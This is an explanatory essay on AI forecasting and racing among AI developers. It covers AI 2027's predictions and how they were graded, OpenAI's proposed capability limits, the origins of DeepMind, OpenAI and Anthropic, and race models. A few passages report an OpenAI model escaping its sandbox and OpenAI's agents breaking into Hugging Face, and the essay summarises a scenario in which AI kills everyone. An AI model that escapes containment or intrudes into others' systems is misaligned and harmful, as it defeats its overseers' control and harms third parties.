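In *AI 2027* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues tried to replace vague warnings with a concrete forecast. Kokotajlo, the lead author, was a researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left the company in 2024. His new nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario in April 2025. If its five authors had each worked on it for nine months at $200,000 a year (again, invented figures), their pay would have totaled $750,000, or about eight minutes' worth of OpenAI's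 2026 compute budget.

In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that speed up its own research, while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. During 2027 the agents take over programming and then research, and superintelligence follows within the year. In one ending the developers slow down and keep control, and in the other they race on and the AI eventually kills everyone.

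The AI 2027 team wrote its story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, then threw the draft away and started again. It drew on trends, expert feedback and war games, in which people play the companies and governments and decide what each would do. Eli Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, but a vague forecast is harder to test or learn from.

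The dates rest partly on METR's time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete. The forecasters had to decide whether the horizon would go on doubling at a steady rate or whether each doubling would be quicker than the last. If a doubling takes four months, ten of them take 40 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, ten take

4 × (1 − 0.9^10) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 26 months

and no number of doublings ever takes more than 40. These figures are only an illustration, but they show how a small assumption can move a forecast by years. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, list this disagreement among the "huge weaknesses" of the method. They added two others, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

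Kokotajlo's record gave readers a reason to take the dates seriously. In 2021 he published a forecast of the next five years, and his co-author Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that most of it came true. The exceptions Alexander names include American chip controls and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy, which both came years earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted.

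### Revisions and results

The title gives the year the team thought most likely, but its members' medians (the dates by which they thought the event as likely as not to have happened) were later. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities. The forecasts have since moved in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
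| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 as the most likely year, with later medians |
| December 2025 | automated coder | late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | automated coder | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | probably during 2027 (the whole team) |

An automated coder exists when a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A superhuman AI researcher exists when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

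AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the team had expected scores to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. The leading American companies were within two months of each other, closer than the three to nine months in the AI 2027 scenario.

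The team used the 65% to calculate new dates by dividing the number of months after the scenario's publication by 0.65. January 2027 is 21 months after publication, and 21 ÷ 0.65 is about 32 months, so that date moves to December 2027. The same method moves the end of the scenario to the middle of 2029. Allowing for slower growth in chips and staff added roughly another year.

The 65% depends on some debatable choices. Averaging all 15 predictions individually gives 75%, but seven of them concern compute, so the team averaged by category instead. The speed-up of AI research scored especially low, at 17%. In a discussion at the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how large the speed-up was in early 2025. The team also graded its own predictions and so could have been lenient, though it published its misses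 and a spreadsheet of results.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, studied the team's models before publication and concluded that superhuman programmers would take longer to arrive than the team forecast. A year later, it found many of the specific predictions "scarily close" to reality. Forecasters in a separate survey also overestimated the top score on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% by the end of 2025 when the result was 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argued that forecasters as a group should not change their views much because of such misses.

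The prediction that had looked worst in February looked much better by November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR's estimate is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. They forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. METR's estimate covers only one company and has a wide range. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that many people remain sceptical. But the scenario's dates are now more credible than they were at the start of the year.

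### Publicity, credibility and the race with China

Some critics think such warnings mainly advertise the product, because a chief executive who says his technology might end the world is also telling investors that it is extremely powerful. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers made a related complaint in 2023, that the pause letter spread hype about imaginary minds while ignoring the harm AI was already doing. Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, has pointed out that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to argue for the opposite.

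This argument is stronger against the companies' warnings than against other people's. Bengio had no frontier model to sell, and Jacob Coxon quit his job at Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". But even an honest warning can raise a company's share price, and the organisers cannot control how investors read it.

A dated forecast can also damage the forecasters' credibility. After the AI 2027 team pushed back its expected dates, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029, and the team published a correction of common misunderstandings that month. The team was partly to blame for the confusion because it had put 2027 in the forecast's title. Its defence is that forecasters who publish numbers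 and revise them give readers something to check. The pause letter avoided this risk because it did not predict when a disaster would happen.

*AI 2027* may have persuaded officials that AI is powerful without persuading them to be careful. In May 2025 Vance told a New York Times columnist that he had read it. When the columnist asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "we can't pause."

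Both men could have reached that view without the scenario, since American politicians were worrying about Chinese AI long before *AI 2027* was published. The race in the story also ends badly for both countries. In July 2026 the team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for a safer path, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He has reached people with power, but there is no sign yet that they have adopted his advice. If *AI 2027* led anyone to speed up AI development, it may have brought AGI slightly closer.

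### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked other developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

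OpenAI would measure ability by perplexity. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested this a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). But the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, and it will not delay anything until developers settle these points.

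This resembles what the pause letter's organisers wanted, so it is tempting to credit them or their successors. The events of the preceding months suggest several other causes:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | The AI Futures Project publishes *AI 2040: Plan A* |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 AI company employees ask for a way to pace AI |
| August | OpenAI pauses some frontier training after a model escapes its sandbox |
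| 6 September | Pachocki writes that no developer can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer |
| 8 September | Coxon announces that he is leaving Anthropic |
| 13 September | Altman publicly supports "pacing" |
| 3 November | Candidates backed by the AI industry do badly in the midterms |
| 10 and 18 November | The AI Futures Project proposes disclosing and reallocating compute |
| 30 November | Altman and Brockman propose limits |

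The August pause, the only documented delay to frontier training in this history, followed an accident. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, reports that the company cited security and alignment as its reasons. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, add that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman and Brockman date their pause to September, so there may have been two pauses, or one that lasted weeks.

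Pressure from employees is the next best-documented cause. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI research. By the latest count it has 1,171 signatories, including Pachocki and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen. Unlike the 2023 pause letter, it did not ask anyone to stop now, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) connects Altman's change of tone to resignations, researchers' warnings and the escapes. That is a journalist's reading of the timing, and Altman had discussed pacing with White House officials earlier in the summer.

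There is less evidence of influence from outside the companies. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, describes Altman's September statement as a response to calls for pacing, but those calls came largely from people inside AI companies. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) says he was echoing Dario Amodei. OpenAI does not seem to have copied the AI Futures Project's November proposals, since those concern how companies divide their compute, whereas OpenAI wants to limit what models can do. OpenAI also already had its own version of the idea of an agreement between developers, which the pause letter quoted in 2023.

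OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want shared limits. It says its pause came "at a real competitive cost", and rules that bind every developer would reduce that disadvantage. It was also short of chips, and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan in September. The midterms may have added pressure, because a company that expects Congress to regulate it has good reason to suggest the rules first.

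Outsiders may still have prepared some of the employees to sign in July. Many of them had spent years in a field where the May 2023 extinction statement, which Altman signed, had made such fears respectable. That influence is plausible but almost impossible to measure. Altman himself kept training larger models for three years after signing, until one of them escaped.

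## Small groups that became developers: DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic began as small groups whose founders said that AGI could be dangerous and set out to build it carefully before someone less careful did. At the end of 2025, the three companies together were using about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, so founding a company has given a few people far more influence than any paper or campaign. But each new company also added a competitor for the existing ones.

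### How the three companies began

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis had designed computer games and earned a doctorate in neuroscience, and Legg had written his thesis on machine superintelligence. Few investors took AGI seriously, so the founders looked for money in the United States. According to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected AI to surpass humans. There they met Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose nonprofit, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had helped start the event. Yudkowsky introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel.

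Thiel invested about $2.25 million in DeepMind, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023). He had stopped investing by late 2012 because he thought AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of the same history, Facebook offered more for DeepMind than Google did, and Elon Musk, a DeepMind investor, also tried to buy it. Hassabis concluded that Mark Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality. He disliked raising money and chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough compute. Google paid more than $500 million in 2014.

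Hassabis hoped to avoid a race by gathering the best researchers in a single project, a little like the Manhattan Project. In 2015 Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans at a meeting of its safety board, and then backed a rival, OpenAI.

That rival was OpenAI, which Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded as a nonprofit in December 2015. They did not want one corporation to control AGI, and promised to work for the benefit of humanity and publish most of their research. Backers pledged $1 billion but gave about $130 million. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project with similar values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. A year later it set up a for-profit arm to pay for compute and raised $1 billion from Microsoft.

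Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety. They wanted to study the safety of large models by building them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute whose fund had also invested in DeepMind, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic would spend that much on compute in a little over a day.

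### Did warnings about AGI start the race?

In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". According to *DoomsdAI*, a New York Times profile reprinted by DT Next, Altman also suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. Yudkowsky has warned for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, and he wants to shut down every company building it.

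The evidence about DeepMind is weaker than the story suggests. Hassabis told the New York Times that he spent a year preparing to meet Thiel and planned to win him over by talking about chess. Thiel had also funded Yudkowsky's institute early on, according to the New Statesman (2025), so the summit was an obvious place to look for him. Hassabis would probably have reached Thiel some other way. If he had failed, he might have had to wait for other investors, but not for long, because Google, Facebook and Musk were all trying to buy the company by early 2014.

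Yudkowsky's influence on OpenAI probably mattered more. OpenAI's founders had absorbed the idea that AGI might decide humanity's future, and they were afraid of leaving AGI to Google. But they also had other motives. Mallaby writes that Musk was still bitter about losing DeepMind. Musk called Hassabis an evil genius, citing a computer game of that name that Hassabis had worked on.

OpenAI then bet on making language models much larger, while DeepMind underestimated how well this would work. If OpenAI had not existed, another developer would have tried it, since Google had published the Transformer in 2017 and had far more compute. But Google was slow to turn its models into products. It seems plausible that large chatbots, and the investment that followed them, arrived a year or two earlier because of OpenAI. Warnings about AGI were only partly responsible for that, because OpenAI's founders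 also had money, ambition and a grudge.

Yudkowsky also drew researchers into the field. The New York Times reporter regularly meets employees of leading AI companies who say that his Harry Potter fan fiction inspired their choice of career. Tallinn's investments also link the safety community to the developers, although his fund owned only about 1% of DeepMind.

A reader can accept a warning that AGI is possible and dangerous and still decide to build it, if he trusts himself more than his competitors. Legg acknowledges that the risks are enormous but thinks "we can get it right", as Henshall reports in TIME. Yudkowsky had a large effect with almost no effort by introducing two scientists to an investor, but he had no control over what they built with the money.

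### The case for a safer competitor

Founders who worry about AGI argue that somebody will build it anyway, so at least one of the leading companies should be careful. A company with its own frontier models can study dangers that do not appear in small ones. It can also show that a precaution is affordable, which makes it harder for other companies to refuse. Governments also consult the companies that build the technology. Hassabis, who now oversees Google's AI work, has proposed a standards body to judge whether models are dangerous. According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Nate Soares, MIRI's president, complained that Hassabis had no plan for handling a model that turned out to be dangerous, but his complaint will reach far fewer officials than the proposal.

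Competition can sometimes improve safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that rivals have a reason to expose each other's faults, and may publish safety research to look more responsible. A single project would race less but might provoke China to speed up. It would also concentrate power, which is the main reason Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good.

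The argument against founding a safer competitor is that other companies speed up when they see a new one. A founder also needs billions of dollars, and investors expect products. Yudkowsky thinks some of Anthropic's employees are noticeably better than the rest of the industry and OpenAI's management is noticeably worse, but he says this makes no difference and the law should treat all the companies alike.

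### What the companies did

Anthropic has the best record to set against these objections. It had a chatbot in 2022 but did not release it, partly to avoid speeding up the race. In September 2023 it published a policy committing it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within eight months. It supported California's SB 53, which trade associations opposed, and it has given METR more access than any other developer has. Another company might have done some of this, but probably not all.

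Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot did not slow OpenAI. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, OpenAI released ChatGPT hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its own. AI companies had until then been fairly cautious about releases, but five months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". Anthropic had sped up a competitor merely by having a product it could release, though perhaps not by much, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 and would probably have released some chatbot within months.

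Anthropic has since moved to the front of the race, and US officials gave its lead as their reason for restricting only its models in June 2026. That February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause even if others did not, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the less careful ones would set the pace. If that argument is right, it was also right when Anthropic made the promise. A competitor that had slowed down in 2023 because it trusted the policy would have been relying on a promise that Anthropic later dropped.

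DeepMind and OpenAI gave up more than Anthropic did. DeepMind's founders, Suleyman most of all, pressed Google to accept an outside ethics and safety board, but they had no lasting success. The Wire's *No, the People Who Are Building AI Don't Know* describes Mallaby's book as a history of failed attempts at governance, from the panel that reviewed DeepMind's health work to the nonprofit board that OpenAI's staff and investors defeated in 2023. OpenAI stopped publishing the details of its best models and has kept competing with DeepMind and Anthropic.

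Founding Anthropic has produced real safety research and some useful rules, but it has not visibly delayed AGI. It almost certainly brought AGI closer by adding billions of dollars and a strong research team to the race. Some of that team would otherwise have stayed at OpenAI and helped build its models, but they might also have argued for more caution there.

### A race between teams that can skip precautions

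*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how an extra competitor changes the risk of disaster. In the model, n teams try to build the first AGI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AGI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

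A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all of them choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing to a successful rival. But if the team was going to win anyway, it has made a disaster more likely, at an expected cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

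ε × s × e ÷ µ = ε ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n)

risk of disaster = 1 − µ ÷ (e × n)

If µ is at least e × n, all teams take full precautions and the risk is zero. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5, and the risk is 50%. If a third team joins, all three choose s = 0.33, and the risk rises to 67%. This happens even though the newcomer is no worse than the others, because every team now has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks.

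More teams do not always make the race more dangerous. In a second version, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. For large µ the risk is

(en − e + 1)ⁿ ÷ ((n + 1)µⁿ)

With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, a third team lowers the risk from 4.7% to 3.1%, though a fifth raises it again:

| Teams | No team knows any capability (µ = 1, e = 1) | Each team knows its own (µ = 4, e = 0.5) |
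|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 75% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 80% | 4.0% |

The second column shows a race in which skill matters much more than recklessness and the teams are on better terms. Judging by their hurried releases, AI companies seem to be in a race more like the one in the first column.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, the same increase as when a third team joins. They found that the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, which is a problem for proposals that developers should publish theirs.

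The model treats all teams alike, so it leaves out the founder who is more careful than her rivals. It is easy to add one. Suppose the third team always takes full precautions, and the other two know this. With µ = 1 and e = 1, their best choice of s solves

s = 1/2 − s³/6

which gives s = 0.48, slightly less than the 0.5 they chose without her. The careful team wins only about 4% of the time, and the total risk is 49.9%, against 50% if she had stayed out. Her company does almost no good because it almost never wins. If it later starts to behave like the others in order to keep up, the risk rises to 67%.

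She could do more by changing how the other teams behave. With three teams, enmity would have to fall from 1 to two-thirds to bring the risk back to 50%. Shared standards or published safety research might reduce enmity somewhat, but the quarrels that produced OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that a new company can also create it.

### When more resources help

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that, unlike Armstrong and colleagues' teams, have a limited budget of resources to divide between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a company more likely to reach AGI first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. Splitting the same total resources among more companies increases the share that goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

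Above a critical number of companies, they go on racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Invented numbers show how this can be rational. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every company 100, whether or not it took part, and that safe AGI earns the winner 40. The winner can expect

0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 100 = −2

while a company that stays out can expect −30. Each company would be better off if nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, it would much rather win. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, gives the same explanation in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). Her co-author Ethan Bueno de Mesquita adds that this is a reason for companies to want regulation, since a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure to cut safety.

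Giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer. If there are fewer companies than the same critical number, it also lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe, because they can spend on safety as well as speed. If there are more, it raises that chance. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

Nobody knows whether the industry has more or fewer competitors than the critical number, which depends on payoffs and risks that nobody can measure. In either case, the model supports donating to an existing careful developer over a new one. A new company that divides up the same chips and researchers raises the risk whatever the number of competitors, while more money for existing companies can lower it if there are few of them. The model's weak point is its assumption that the pool of resources is fixed. Anthropic took staff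 from OpenAI, but it also attracted money that OpenAI might never have received.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, drops that assumption and gives every company its own compute. A company in this model accepts another month's delay only if the delay cuts the total hazard (roughly, the accumulated risk of catastrophe) by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies and r is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how much a month's lead improves a company's odds of winning the main commercial prize, and π is that prize's share of the industry's value. The first term grows with N because each company counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second term also grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. With Gan's numbers, the total is 5.0% a month for two companies, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four, and the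 probability of catastrophe is 53%, 75% and 81% respectively.

These percentages are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and chose κ so that three companies would put half their compute into research. The direction of the effect is more robust than its size. If each new company adds its own fixed amount of danger, the total risk still rises with the number of companies, even though each may race less hard when there are more of them.

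Models give different results on whether one careful company slows the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if the company can make a credible commitment. In Gan's main case, slight restraint by one of three companies does not change the others' speed, and even strong restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes an outcome in which the leader sometimes pauses but a company that is behind always races. A new company starts behind, so its founders would have to act against their own interests from the beginning to hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a further difficulty it calls the Saviour's Trap, in which a company that believes AGI would be safer in its own hands has an extra reason to win.

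A public developer might avoid some of this because it does not need to win customers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can help by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private companies to slow down. The Harris School article mentions Switzerland as moving in this direction, but Apertus, the Swiss public model, is too far from the frontier to change OpenAI's or Anthropic's plans.

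Gan also examines the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties or limit on speed. In Gan's model, if audits made all three companies raise the share of compute they use for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, and the companies would lose part of the benefit by racing harder. A common rule on speed signed by all six companies in the accord would achieve more than adding a seventh company with good intentions.

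### Is the route still open?

Safe Superintelligence shows what founding an AGI company now requires. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024. He said its first product would be a safe superintelligence, so it would not be under pressure to sell anything sooner. Within three months it had raised $1 billion with about ten employees. In April 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, though it had not released a model. One of its three founders, Daniel Gross, left for Meta that summer.

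Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and raised $2 billion within five months. Its first product, Tinker, came out that October and lets customers fine-tune open-weight models that other companies trained. Tinker is useful to small research groups, but it did not make the company a frontier developer. By January 2026, several of its co-founders had left for Meta or OpenAI.

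Investors are still willing to fund start-ups. The first $2 billion Murati raised was almost 900 times Thiel's investment in DeepMind. Yet the $3 billion that Safe Superintelligence had raised by April 2025 would cover only about three weeks of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. Distilling stronger models would let a start-up do more with the money, but would not put it in the lead.

The founders have changed too. Legg came to DeepMind from a university research post, while Sutskever and Murati had helped run OpenAI before starting their own companies. SpaceXAI, the youngest of the five large American developers, began in 2023 as xAI. Its founder, Musk, was already one of the richest people in the world. A little-known academic group would struggle to raise a hundredth of what these later founders did.

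A small group could still become a frontier developer if it invented a method that saved a great deal of compute and kept that method secret. Safe Superintelligence is betting on something like this. But such a group would have to prove that the method works at scale, which takes compute it lacks, and keep staff whom richer companies can hire away. Once its models were good enough to sell, it would also have to choose whether to sell them, as Anthropic's founders did.
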